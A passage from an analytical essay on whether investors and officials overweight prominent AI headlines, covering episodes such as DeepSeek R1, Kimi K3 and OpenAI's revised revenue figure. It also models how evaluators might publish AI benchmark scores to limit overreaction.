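| Did old facts move them once the facts became prominent? | Only those who hadn't known the facts | Also those who had | Mostly those who hadn't read the details |
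| Did they act on what they expected others to do? | No | Yes | No |

When a reaction reverses after a wrong number is corrected, the reversal shows that the number mattered but not why, because a sensible investor who believed the number would also change her mind. A missing reversal can be more informative. It suggests either that something else caused the reaction, or that people who know about the correction doubt that others do. In the running example, this doubt is why managers largely follow a score that they privately know is out of date.

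A reaction to old facts is good evidence of overweighting only if the people who reacted already knew those facts. If a fund manager first hears in January about a cost figure published in December, the figure is new to her, and selling may be the right response.

Expectations are the most direct evidence but the hardest to observe. An observer needs to know both what a company believes about AI progress and what it spends, but usually knows only the spending. A survey like the one Svensson proposed could reveal the beliefs. Without one, the evidence is mostly what traders and commentators say about traders.

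### Nvidia in January 2025

DeepSeek published its $5.6 million cost figure for V3 in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific tests. On 27 January, shares in the chip designer Nvidia fell 17%. The company lost close to $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss in US history (NBC DFW, *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*, 2025). Shares in Broadcom, which also designs chips, fell more than 19%, and the US-listed shares of TSMC, which manufactures them, fell more than 15% (Fortune, 2025).

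The cost figure was therefore at least a month old, and the model had been available for a week. The main change in the meantime was that more people were paying attention. By 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US app store, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), which treats that day as the peak of public attention. But the study chose the date using app rankings, press coverage and the market fall itself, so the date isn't independent evidence that attention drove the fall.

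Investors also had some new evidence. R1 cost $0.55 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $2.19 per million of output, while an early version of o1 cost $15 and $60, about 27 times as much. The low cost of training also became more significant once the resulting model could compete with o1. Usage figures for R1 and outside analyses appeared only during the week after its release.

Investors also distinguished between companies. From the close on Friday 24 January to the close on Monday 27 January, Amazon rose 0.2% and Meta 1.9%, according to Taboga. Both buy huge quantities of chips and would gain if they needed fewer. Investors who had simply lost faith in AI would probably have sold their shares too.

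Part of the fall may have come from people misreading DeepSeek's cost figure, which covered only one training run. But the figure was also far below estimates for other single runs. Taboga cites estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1, or 14 and 30 times DeepSeek's figure. He adds that DeepSeek's claims were mostly self-reported and that later analyses raised doubts about them.

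No agreed correction replaced the $5.6 million figure, so the episode doesn't clearly show whether people would have reversed course after one. Nvidia's shares regained almost 9% on 28 January without a correction, which may mean that some sellers had overreacted. Demand for chips later rose as lower token prices led people to use many more tokens, and Nvidia took in $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier. Investors who sold because they expected demand to fall were wrong, but their forecast may still have been reasonable.

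The episode is therefore consistent with overweighting but does not establish it, because the share price does not show why traders sold. Some may have read the V3 figure in December and sold in January because they expected others to sell, which would be overweighting the news. Others may have first heard of DeepSeek that weekend and sold because they had learned something new.

### A second Chinese model, and a different set of losers

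Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Like R1, K3 performed almost as well as the best American models, but it wasn't remarkably cheap. Artificial Analysis spent $2,437 running its Intelligence Index tests on K3, only 29% less than it spent on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Taboga compared the reactions to the two releases.

| Shares | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
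|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (US-listed chip companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI developer) | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI developer) | no data | −35.1% |

The overall falls were almost identical, but the largest losses were at different companies. In January 2025 investors mostly sold shares in companies that supply computing power, which made sense if they believed that AI had become much cheaper to build. In July 2026 shares in Moonshot's direct rivals fell most. Zhipu had offered the highest-scoring *open-weight* model (one that anyone can download and run) until K3 overtook it. Alibaba also develops open-weight models but has many other businesses, and its shares barely moved.

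Given this difference, investors seem to have responded to what each release implied, not just to the headline "Chinese AI catches up". Taboga warns, however, that the July figures also reflect company earnings, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, and he does not try to isolate the effect of either model.

Prices also moved almost at once in July 2026, whereas in January 2025 they took a week. Investors may have remembered January 2025, expected others to sell on similar news, and sold to match them. But journalists and analysts were also watching Chinese developers more closely by then, so the facts may have spread faster.

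### Product news and software shares in February 2026

Some headlines contained no number. At the end of January 2026, Anthropic added plug-ins for particular professions to Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work, including one that reviewed contracts. On 3 February, Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, lost about 16% of its value, and LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, lost about 20%. Other software and data companies also fell.

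The contract plug-in consisted largely of written instructions for a model that customers could already use, so a careful observer would have learned little from it about AI ability. It did show that Anthropic wanted to sell directly to these companies' customers, which was news about competition.

The fall in IBM's shares on 23 February is better evidence that prominence mattered. They fell about 13% after Anthropic described how Claude could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still run on IBM mainframes. IBM had been selling an AI tool for much the same job since 2023. A shareholder who knew this had little new reason to sell, unless she thought Anthropic's product was much better or expected others to sell. Investors were also worried that day about new American tariffs and a widely shared essay that imagined mass white-collar unemployment by 2028,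 so Anthropic's post may explain only part of the fall.

This episode had no number to correct. It may take years to learn whether AI will replace these companies' products, and until then even a large recovery in their shares would be hard to interpret.

### Seventy billion dollars or fifty

OpenAI's revenue offers the best test, because the press published a number and revised it nine days later. On 29 September 2026, after a report by Axios, Reuters published *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says*. Annualised revenue often means one month's revenue multiplied by 12. On 8 October the *Financial Times* reported that the September figure was close to $50 billion.

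| Date | News | Share prices |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | OpenAI's revenue said to be near $70 billion | Oracle up 5.3% |
| 7 October | Broadcom said to be arranging $50 billion in financing for OpenAI | Chip index falls |
| 8 October | Oil price jumps; OpenAI's revenue said to be near $50 billion | Oracle down 5.5%, chip index down 3.4%, Nasdaq Composite down 1.25% |
| 9 October | A source says the higher figure included partners' revenue | Nasdaq Composite up 0.6%, chip index falls again |
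| 12–16 October | Worries about the debts of companies building data centres | Nasdaq Composite down 4.5% over the week |

Oracle's shares reacted strongly because the company provides computing power to OpenAI, which accounts for about half of Oracle's backlog of computing orders, according to an analyst Reuters quoted. Over the two days of revenue news, the shares fell a net half a percent.

The two revenue figures didn't measure the same thing, but reports differ on how the higher one arose. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), the gap came mainly from an attempt to make OpenAI comparable with Anthropic, which, unlike OpenAI, counts sales of its models through cloud companies such as Amazon. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) adds that the American broadcaster CNBC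 had reported the earlier figure as $68 billion, and that a source told CNBC it included gross revenue from partnerships.

Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) says that investors took an estimate of $40 billion for August and added the 70% growth that OpenAI had reported, which gives exactly $68 billion. But Reuters had said that the growth of more than 70% was measured from the beginning of July. If so, investors who applied it to an August figure counted part of the growth twice.

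The other numbers fit this explanation fairly well. If OpenAI's annualized revenue reached $50 billion in September after growing by 70%, it was about $29 billion at the start of July. Its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, or about $27 billion a year. The $70 billion figure implies a starting point of $41 billion, which would have required a sudden jump or a different way of counting. Both explanations could be partly true, since the $40 billion estimate may have included partners' sales.

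Either way, everyone who took the headline at face value made the same error of about 40%. Bloomberg reported, according to Inc. Russia (2026), that OpenAI expected to reach or pass $70 billion by the end of 2026, so the September headline may have been only about three months early.

*U.S. Stocks Close Mostly Lower On Spike In Oil Prices* (RTTNews, 2026) reports that shares fell early on 8 October amid fears of war and higher oil prices, began to recover when President Trump denied planning an attack on Iran before the elections, and then fell again after the *Financial Times* report. This order is reasonable evidence that the revenue figure caused part of the day's fall.

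Chip shares did not simply fall and then recover. The Business Times' *US stocks* (2026) reports that their main index fell for an eighth trading day in a row on 16 October, so the run began on 7 October, the day before the *Financial Times* report. News of the financing plans also came out on 7 October, and The Business Times said it had raised fears that technology companies' heavy borrowing would make capital scarcer. The index also fell on 9 October, when CNBC's source explained the difference between the two revenue figures. The Nasdaq Composite regained half of its loss that day, and RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Show Notable Move Back To The Upside* (2026) gave the explanation as one reason for the gain, alongside hopes of strong company earnings.

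If chip investors had sold only because of the revenue figure, they should have bought back some shares once they learned that OpenAI's sales hadn't dropped. They may have been waiting for others to buy first. A simpler explanation is that they were worried about debt. The bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell so far that week that their yields passed 15%, and the Nasdaq had its worst week since June, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 10/16/2026* (2026).

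The episode also shows that a public number can still be unclear. Hürriyet Daily News reports that investors treat the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic as the clearest signal of demand for AI, although the two companies calculate it differently. People who bought Oracle on 29 September had probably misunderstood the figure, which is enough to explain their purchases without assuming that they wanted to match other investors.

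### "AGI has arrived"

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang posted that "AGI has arrived". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people at almost any mental task. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, an opinion piece by an AI engineer, points out that OpenAI didn't make this claim itself, and that Huang tends to announce such victories when his company benefits. Huang added in the same post that 400,000 more Nvidia chips were about to come online.

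The piece warns readers about the harness behind Astra's scores, but it wrongly says that Astra essentially tied with its predecessor, Sol, on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness. Astra's score there was eight times as high as Sol's. The mistake may have come from the Intelligence Index, where the two did tie. The launch coverage therefore both exaggerated and understated Astra's results.

The post is good evidence of exuberant talk, but it is much harder to show that the phrase changed what anyone did. That would require finding purchases, hiring decisions or budgets that depended on the post. Nobody can correct the phrase as the press corrected OpenAI's revenue figure, because people don't agree on a test for AGI. The researcher Ethan Mollick prefers "jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others.

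### Were investors pricing real uncertainty?

All these price movements could have happened without anyone overreacting. Share prices depend on profits far in the future, so small changes in long-run expectations can have large effects. In a standard formula, a share is worth next year's payout divided by the return investors require minus the growth rate of payouts. If investors require 10% a year and expect growth of 6%, the share is worth 25 times the payout. If they cut their growth forecast to 5.2%, it is worth about 21 times the payout, or 17% less.

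A 17% fall in Nvidia's shares could therefore reflect a change of less than one percentage point in expected growth. Nobody in January 2025 could estimate Nvidia's long-run growth that precisely, and a surprisingly cheap rival to o1 gave investors reason to revise their estimates. Sensible investors would also produce large swings in both directions if the evidence kept changing.

Taboga's comparison supports the sceptic, because investors sold different companies when the two releases had different implications. The delay in January 2025 and IBM's fall are harder to explain, since in both cases old facts seem to have moved prices. But a sceptic can reply that investors have limited time, and that front-page news reaches people who don't read technical reports.

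In *Short-Term Market Moves Won't Give Us the Answers on AI*, Wiggins (2026), who writes about investors' behaviour, says he thinks AI's consequences are uncertain, but that aggressive trading and exaggerated stories amplify the uncertainty. He describes short-term traders who change their positions according to how they expect others to react, often regardless of whether the news is meaningful. This is almost exactly the behaviour that Keynes described and Morris and Shin modelled. He also describes investors who care about companies' long-run value but overreact to each piece of news because they are so unsure. These investors may overreact without any wish to match what others do.

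Wiggins offers his own judgement, not data on trades. Hock Tan, the chief executive of Broadcom, was blunter. He told a conference in October 2026 that many investors had no idea what they were investing in, and said "It's almost like they are in a casino gambling" (The Standard, *Intel and Broadcom chiefs*, 2026). He was defending OpenAI's valuation at the time, and his company sells chips, so he had reasons to blame investors for the fall. He was also accusing them of misreading the technology.

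It is often unclear which news moved prices. On 28 September, shares in the chip companies Micron, Intel, Qualcomm and Arm fell by up to 8.7% after OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026). Oil prices and bond yields also rose that day. Nvidia gained 1.7%, helped by a larger share buyback programme and a report that China might let its companies buy Nvidia's newest chips. The next day, the $70 billion headline appeared and Oracle's shares rose.

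Share prices don't show how many traders revised their forecasts and how many guessed what others would do, the same limitation that Huo and Pedroni found in aggregate data. Researchers could learn more from brokers' records of individual trades, especially trades by investors who demonstrably knew the facts before the headline.

### What officials did

None of this shows that governments overweight AI headlines. Officials don't resell assets to one another every day as traders do, and they act slowly enough that other events can also influence their decisions.

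Officials responded to DeepSeek soon after it became famous. On 27 January 2025, President Trump called the company's success a wake-up call for American industry. Italy's data protection authority moved to block the chatbot on 30 January, and Australia banned it from government devices on 4 February. Both were mainly concerned about how users' data was handled. That concern didn't depend on how cheaply DeepSeek had trained its model, and it had applied when the chatbot was still obscure. But a chatbot poses a larger risk when it collects data from millions of people, so the officials may have judged that the risk had grown.

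Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. That week the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, met the heads of large American banks to discuss the danger it posed.

The UK's AI Security Institute partly confirmed the main claim with its test on an undefended network, so officials had no obvious error to correct. The claim's prominence may still have mattered. Anthropic had said in February that an earlier model had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software, and no comparable meeting is known to have followed. But Mythos was a stronger model, and officials may have had private information from Anthropic.

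The wish to act together could be a good reason for such a meeting, because banks depend on one another's systems and a bank that repairs its software is safer if the others do too. By gathering the chief executives in one room, officials let each know that the others had heard the warning. If the warning had been exaggerated, the banks would have lost some time and repaired some flaws early. In terms of the earlier model, λ was low, and the officials may have been right to give the announcement more weight than its accuracy alone justified.

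### Reassuring headlines

If errors in headlines run equally in both directions, complacency should be as common as overreaction. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 to great expectations, and many users were disappointed. This was partly because of a fault in the software that chooses which version of the model answers each question. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the fault had made GPT-5 seem much less clever. At launch, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, longer than any earlier model's and in line with the trend.

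Some officials drew comfort from the launch. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote two days later that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. METR's figure was as public as the complaints, but far fewer people discussed it. The officials' reaction fits overweighting, because the more prominent of two equally available signals counted for more. It also fits ordinary bias, since both men already opposed heavy regulation and so had reason to welcome a disappointing model.

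Decisions delayed because of GPT-5 are hard to find. Companies kept buying chips, as Nvidia's later revenue shows, and the White House already favoured light regulation before the launch. Showing complacency would require evidence that officials postponed a planned safety test, law or budget because of the launch.

Later that month, newspapers reported that 95% of AI pilots at companies were failing. The source was *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from MIT's NANDA group based on about 50 interviews, 150 survey responses and 300 publicly described projects. It found that 60% of organisations had evaluated specialised AI tools, 20% had started a pilot and 5% had put a tool into use. By those numbers, three quarters of the organisations that started pilots failed. The report contributed to the confusion by using the 95% figure loosely.

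On 19 August the Nasdaq Composite fell about 1.5%, and Palantir, which sells data software, lost about 9%. Commentators blamed the report and Altman's recent remark that investors were overexcited about AI. The headline was bad news for investors but reassuring for anyone worried about jobs or safety, because it suggested that AI would change companies slowly. Readers could have found the mistake by opening the report, so misreading explains much of the headline's influence, even if nobody was trying to match what others did. Anyone who knew about the mistake but sold because most others didn't know about it would have been overweighting the headline.

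METR itself published the third reassuring number, in July 2025. It had paid 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and let them use AI on a random half. The programmers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

METR warned that the result might not apply to other programmers, tasks or later tools, but people often quoted the 19% slowdown without these caveats. In February 2026 METR published new estimates, in which programmers from the earlier study took about 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new recruits took about 4% less. METR considered these figures unreliable, mainly because some programmers no longer wanted to do any tasks without AI. Those programmers probably gain the most from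 AI, so the true saving may well be larger.

The study complicates the case against relying on headlines. In Morris and Shin's model, a public signal does harm only when people have much better evidence of their own. These programmers had used the tools themselves and were still wrong by about 40 percentage points. In early 2025, the public number was more accurate than their own impressions, and they would have been right to give it a great deal of weight. The danger was that people would still rely on it a year later for newer tools.

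Nobody has measured whether people delayed decisions in response. Programmers clearly didn't abandon AI, since METR had trouble finding enough who would work without it. Any delays may have come from managers and officials who don't program, but that is a guess. Unlike a fall in share prices, a decision to wait leaves little public record, so the lack of documented delays is weak evidence that there were none.

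## Ways of publishing AI indicators that limit overreaction

Morris and Shin compared publishing a figure to everyone with publishing nothing, but people who publish AI indicators can also decide who sees a number, how clearly, how soon, and alongside which other numbers. Economists worked out most of the theory with central banks in mind, so applying it to AI evaluators is an inference.

In the running example, the score is typically off by 10 points and a trial by 5, with r = 3/4 and λ = 1. The loss (V without its minus sign) is 0.25 if nobody sees the score and 0.3125 if everybody does. To improve on withholding the score, a way of publishing it has to bring the loss below 0.25.

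### Telling only some people

Cornand and Heinemann (2006), in *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination*, proposed partial publicity, in which only a share P of people receive the public signal. The others can't react to its error, and those who receive it have reason to rely on it less.

Baeriswyl and Cornand give the best share for any λ as

P = (σ²private + σ²public)/[(2λ − 2 + 3r)σ²public]

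where each σ² is the variance of a signal's error, or one divided by its precision. A result above 1 means that everyone should see the signal, and so does a zero or negative value in the square brackets. In the running example, P is 1.25/2.25, or 0.56.

| Who sees the score | Average weight on it | Loss | Typical miss of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0.25 | 5.0 points |
| Everybody | 0.50 | 0.3125 | 5.6 points |
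| 56% of managers | 0.17 | 0.229 | 4.8 points |
| Everybody, each misreading it by typically 10 points | 0.17 | 0.229 | 4.8 points |

The managers who see the score give it a weight of 0.30, and the rest give it none. A 10-point error in the score then moves the average budget by 1.7 points instead of 5.

In this model, telling a few people is always better than telling nobody, because they gain useful evidence and are too few to sway everyone else. VoxEU's *Can central banks talk too much* makes the same case for authorities whose information is rather imprecise. Cornand and Heinemann also showed that a signal should go to everyone if it is at least twice as precise as private evidence, however much people want to match one another's actions.

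This partly answers Svensson. In the example, publishing to everyone is better than publishing nothing once the score's typical error falls below 7.1 points, but publishing to a limited audience is better still until the error falls to about 4.5 points. The advantage over publishing to everyone shrinks quickly as the error falls. The best limited audience reduces the typical miss from 5.0 points to 4.6 when the error is 7.1 points, but only from 4.12 to 4.08 when the error is 5 points.

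The best share also depends on the audience. If λ is 2, the earlier guess for AI developers choosing how fast to go, only 29% of them should see the score. If λ is 0.05 and r is 0.9, as might be the case for governments considering a joint slowdown that they can undo, all the governments should see it. So should all managers whose own evidence is typically off by 20 points, and most officials probably have evidence about that imprecise.

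All this assumes that readers take into account the people who haven't seen the number, which Baeriswyl and Cornand's participants failed to do. If the 56% of managers who see the score ignored the others and kept giving it a weight of 0.50, the loss would be 0.285, which is higher than if the score were not published.

### Leaks and fairness

Cornand and Heinemann suggest limiting the audience for a figure by, for example, inviting only a few journalists, giving a speech without publishing the text, or putting the figure deep inside a website. They expect few deliberate leaks because, in a zero-sum race to match others, an insider who passes the figure on loses an advantage, and no insider would want everyone to know it. An insider who did gain from spreading it would prefer to skew it towards her own view, so people should trust her version less than an official one.

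That reasoning fits traders better than it fits people who work on AI, who may have reasons to publicize results that the model leaves out. A developer with a flattering score wants customers to see it, and a researcher alarmed by a test result may want the public to know.

Hüning and Meub (2016), in *Optimal Public Information Dissemination*, added leaks and press coverage to the model. People who see the score act first, and the others act after they receive a garbled version. The first group expects the score to spread, so they rely on it more. If the leaked version adds an error as large as the score's own, then by their formulas informed managers put a weight of 0.375 on the score instead of 0.30, and the best share of managers to inform falls from 56% to about a quarter.

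The loss at that lower share is 0.226, so a garbled leak does little damage if the publisher plans for it. An exact leak is much worse because everyone then has the same score, and the loss returns to 0.3125 whatever share the publisher told. A central banker's remarks at a private dinner may well reach outsiders in garbled form, but a benchmark score is short enough to pass on exactly in a text message.

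Leaving people out is also unfair. Baeriswyl and Cornand doubt that a central bank could defend withholding important information from part of the public, and they note that Federal Reserve officials stressed equal access when the Fed introduced regular press conferences in 2011. An AI evaluator that briefed only half of the fund managers would let them trade ahead of the other half.

The objection is stronger when the news concerns danger, because the people left out might include a hospital or a power company that needed to prepare. If the public later learned that officials had told only a chosen group, it would have reason to doubt their later reassurances. In the example, limiting the audience reduces the typical error by a fifth of a point, which is a small gain compared with these harms. There can be good reasons to keep the details of a dangerous capability confidential, but the risk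 that people will overweight the news isn't a strong one.

### Telling everyone, but less clearly

Partial transparency relies on ambiguity instead. Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan joked in 1987 that he had learned to "mumble with great incoherence". If listeners interpret a statement differently, their errors largely cancel out, and nobody can be sure how the others interpreted it.

Baeriswyl and Cornand proved that ambiguity and a limited audience are equivalent in the model. If σ²misreading is the variance of each person's reading error, the matching share is

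P = (σ²private + σ²public)/(σ²private + σ²public + σ²misreading)

For every share of people told, some degree of ambiguity produces the same average weight and the same expected loss, whatever the value of λ. In the example, telling 56% of managers the score is equivalent on both measures to telling all of them in a way that each typically misreads by 10 points. The errors are spread differently, though. Under ambiguity, every manager's budget typically misses by 4.8 points, while with a limited audience, managers who see the score typically miss by 4.6 points and the rest by 5.0.

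Blurring an indicator limits overreaction only if the error differs from reader to reader. If a publisher added a random error to a score before printing it, everyone would share that error. This is why Cornand and Heinemann argue that officials should make their information as accurate as possible, even if only some people receive it.

It is hard to make a number usefully ambiguous, since everyone reads 62.7% the same way. Baeriswyl and Cornand suggest that a central bank could widen the range around its inflation forecast. An AI evaluator could do the same with a score, but a range wider than the evidence justifies misstates the score's accuracy, and the evaluator would lose credibility if anyone found out.

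Evaluators can honestly choose how wide an interval to publish. A commenter in the online discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* points out that METR publishes 95% intervals, as is standard, but could have published narrower ones at a lower confidence level. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13. A 68% interval for the same estimate would span a factor of about 4. The wider interval leaves readers more room to differ about the likely value, but only if they see it, and a newspaper may print just the central figure.

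### Waiting for better data

A publisher can also delay a number until it is more accurate. Morris and Shin describe the choice between early, noisy figures and later, more accurate ones as a familiar problem for statistical offices. They mention Australia's move from monthly to quarterly trade figures and a debate in Japan about whether to publish preliminary GDP estimates at all. Because people give public numbers extra weight, the harm from errors in an early release may outweigh the benefit of having it sooner.

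The harm from delaying publication depends on how fast the fundamental changes. METR's time horizon has been doubling about every four months, so at that pace a figure for the best model is 4% too low after a week and about 40% too low after three months. A quarterly calendar may suit a trade balance but would leave readers of AI indicators with a badly outdated number. Some readers could correct for the delay by extending the trend, but this would fail if the trend had just changed, which is when they would most need the new figure.

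METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports a mistake in the model METR uses to estimate time horizons. The mistake had inflated recent models' horizons, and fixing it lowered them by up to 20%. Earlier models' figures changed less, so the error was largest in the results people were most likely to be discussing. At a doubling time of four months, an error of that size equals about five weeks of progress. Delaying publication longer than that to catch the mistake would have left the published figure for the best model further from the truth than the mistake did.

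Waiting a few days is a much better tradeoff. A second person checking the GPT-6 Astra launch post the day before publication could probably have caught the figures that OpenAI later changed, with almost no downside.

Waiting longer to publish often wouldn't help much. A statistical office that waits receives more returns from exporters, but METR's largest errors come from having too few long tasks, and they will remain until someone writes more tasks and pays people to attempt them. In the meantime, developers would keep publishing their own scores, and these less independent numbers could become the most prominent if evaluators held back theirs.

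Evaluators could instead publish in stages. Hüning and Meub find that a central bank can do better by telling some people first and the rest later, in less exact terms, which creates two smaller focal points instead of one large one. This works only as long as the bank can keep the later message from matching the earlier one too closely. Evaluators could also label a first figure as provisional, as statistical offices do, but the label is useful only if readers act on it.

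### Publishing several measures

Publishing several noisy indicators might do less harm than publishing one, because their errors could cancel out. The next table assumes that every manager sees all the scores, that each score is typically off by 10 points, and that managers know how correlated the errors are.

| Number of scores | Loss if errors are unrelated | Loss if half of each score's error variance is shared |
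|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.25 |

When the errors are unrelated, one score leaves managers worse off than no scores, and two leave them as well off as no scores. Four scores reduce the loss to 0.17, and each further score reduces it more.

In this example, when half the error is shared, publishing any number of scores is no better than publishing none. The shared half never averages out, and it is just large enough to cancel the benefit of the other information in the scores. AI benchmarks share flaws because most favour tasks that a computer can mark. Another test of the same kind would therefore add little, but a measure with different weaknesses, such as a record of how much real work AI agents complete, could add much more.

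Readers also have limited attention. In the model from *Public Communication and Information Acquisition*, people choose how many of an authority's signals to observe. If they don't read every new signal, they end up with different information and their actions become less coordinated, which is harmful when society benefits from coordination. *Optimal communication* (Morris and Shin, 2007) describes a general trade-off between how precise information is and how well a group shares an understanding of it.

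It isn't so bad for managers to read different scores, by the measure used here, which gives no credit for matching each other. If there are four scores with unrelated errors and a different quarter of the managers reads each one, the loss is 0.20. This is worse than if everyone read all four, but much better than if everyone read the same one.

In practice, the press and social media may choose one score for everyone. The loss is then 0.3125 again, the same as if only that score had been published. It would be worse if newspapers always led with the most striking result. The highest of four unbiased scores, each typically off by 10 points, is on average about 10 points too high. Publishing more measures could therefore turn random errors into hype, while always quoting the lowest score would produce complacency.

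### Whether anyone reads the warnings

Evaluators already publish many warnings, such as METR's confidence intervals and ARC Prize's separate scores for two harnesses. Epoch AI rates the benchmarks themselves, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that it is "too early to tell".

If readers absorbed such warnings, the benefit would be larger than any from limiting the audience. Suppose managers wrongly believe that the score is as accurate as their trials, with a typical error of 5 points. They give it a weight of 0.80, and their budgets typically miss by 8.1 points. Once they all know that its typical error is 10 points, they lower the weight to 0.50 and typically miss by 5.6 points.

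It isn't enough for each manager to learn this separately. A manager who has read the warning but thinks nobody else has expects the others to keep giving the score a weight of 0.80. Her own best weight is then 0.68, a reduction less than half as large as it would be if everyone knew that everyone had read the warning. The warning therefore has its full effect only when it is as public as the score, which suggests putting the interval in the headline or on the chart, where people can see that others have seen it. A footnote in the methods section might change little even if it reached every specialist.

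There is little evidence on whether people notice the caveats published with AI indicators, and most of it comes from people who complain that others miss them. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by a main contributor to the original time-horizon paper, says that many people overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. Some also think a five-hour horizon means that a model can work alone for five hours, but the hours are the time a person would need.

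METR's first time horizons paper did not predict that within five years AI would be able to do anything a remote worker does in a month, but *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* says that many people read it that way.

*How to game the METR plot* found that only 14 of METR's tasks fell between one and four hours, the range in which the best models made their progress in 2025. One more success among 14 tasks raises the success rate by about 7 percentage points. METR had published the task data, as the post acknowledges, but people were still drawing large conclusions about national competition and research priorities from those few tasks.

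Newspapers don't seem to do much better, judging by Infobae's headline about Anthropic and TNW's comparison of scores from different harnesses. These cases show that some caveats get lost, but not how often, because people don't write posts about readers who understood the interval.

Researchers could test the effect of publishing intervals directly and cheaply by showing investors or officials the same score with and without its interval, asking each of them to estimate AI progress, and then asking what they think the others estimated. The effect may be small, since participants in Baeriswyl and Cornand's experiment knew the exact error ranges and still trusted the noisiest hint too much.

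### The case for publishing more

Many economists would oppose publishing less information about AI progress. On Svensson's view, publishers should respond to a noisy benchmark by building a better one. Even Cornand and Heinemann, who proposed releasing information to only part of the audience, would not make an indicator less precise, because they proved that a more precise signal always raises welfare when the publisher chooses the audience well. Hellwig and others who think society gains when people's actions match would go further and publish the indicator to everyone.

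Disclosure also lets outsiders find mistakes. The complaint about the 14 tasks was possible only because METR had released details of its tasks.

Making scores more precise takes a lot of work, however. If a score's error comes only from having too few tasks, halving the error takes four times as many tasks, and people must spend long hours on each long task. According to a reply in the discussion of METR's benchmark, several researcher-years have gone into measuring human times that are still incomplete, and the difficulty will probably grow exponentially as tasks get longer. The reply adds that longer tasks may be less valid, because most work that takes people more than 16 hours isn't self-contained. METR itself warns that its results depend more on choices of analysis as models approach the top of its suite, so even a well-funded evaluator may be unable to produce a precise headline number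 for the best models.

Money for making the public score more precise might do more good if spent on improving managers' own trials. In the running example, doubling the precision of the score lowers the loss from 0.3125 to 0.25, while doubling the precision of the trials lowers it to 0.167. An evaluator could publish its test software, marking rules and advice on designing trials, so that a hospital or law firm could run a decent test on its own work for less money. Cheaper testing would also reduce how much a good public score crowds out private research.

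Publishing the tasks themselves is riskier, because the answers may end up in models' training data, as may have happened with SWE-bench Verified. An evaluator could release the method and a few sample tasks and keep the other tasks private, but outsiders would have to trust its description of the private ones.
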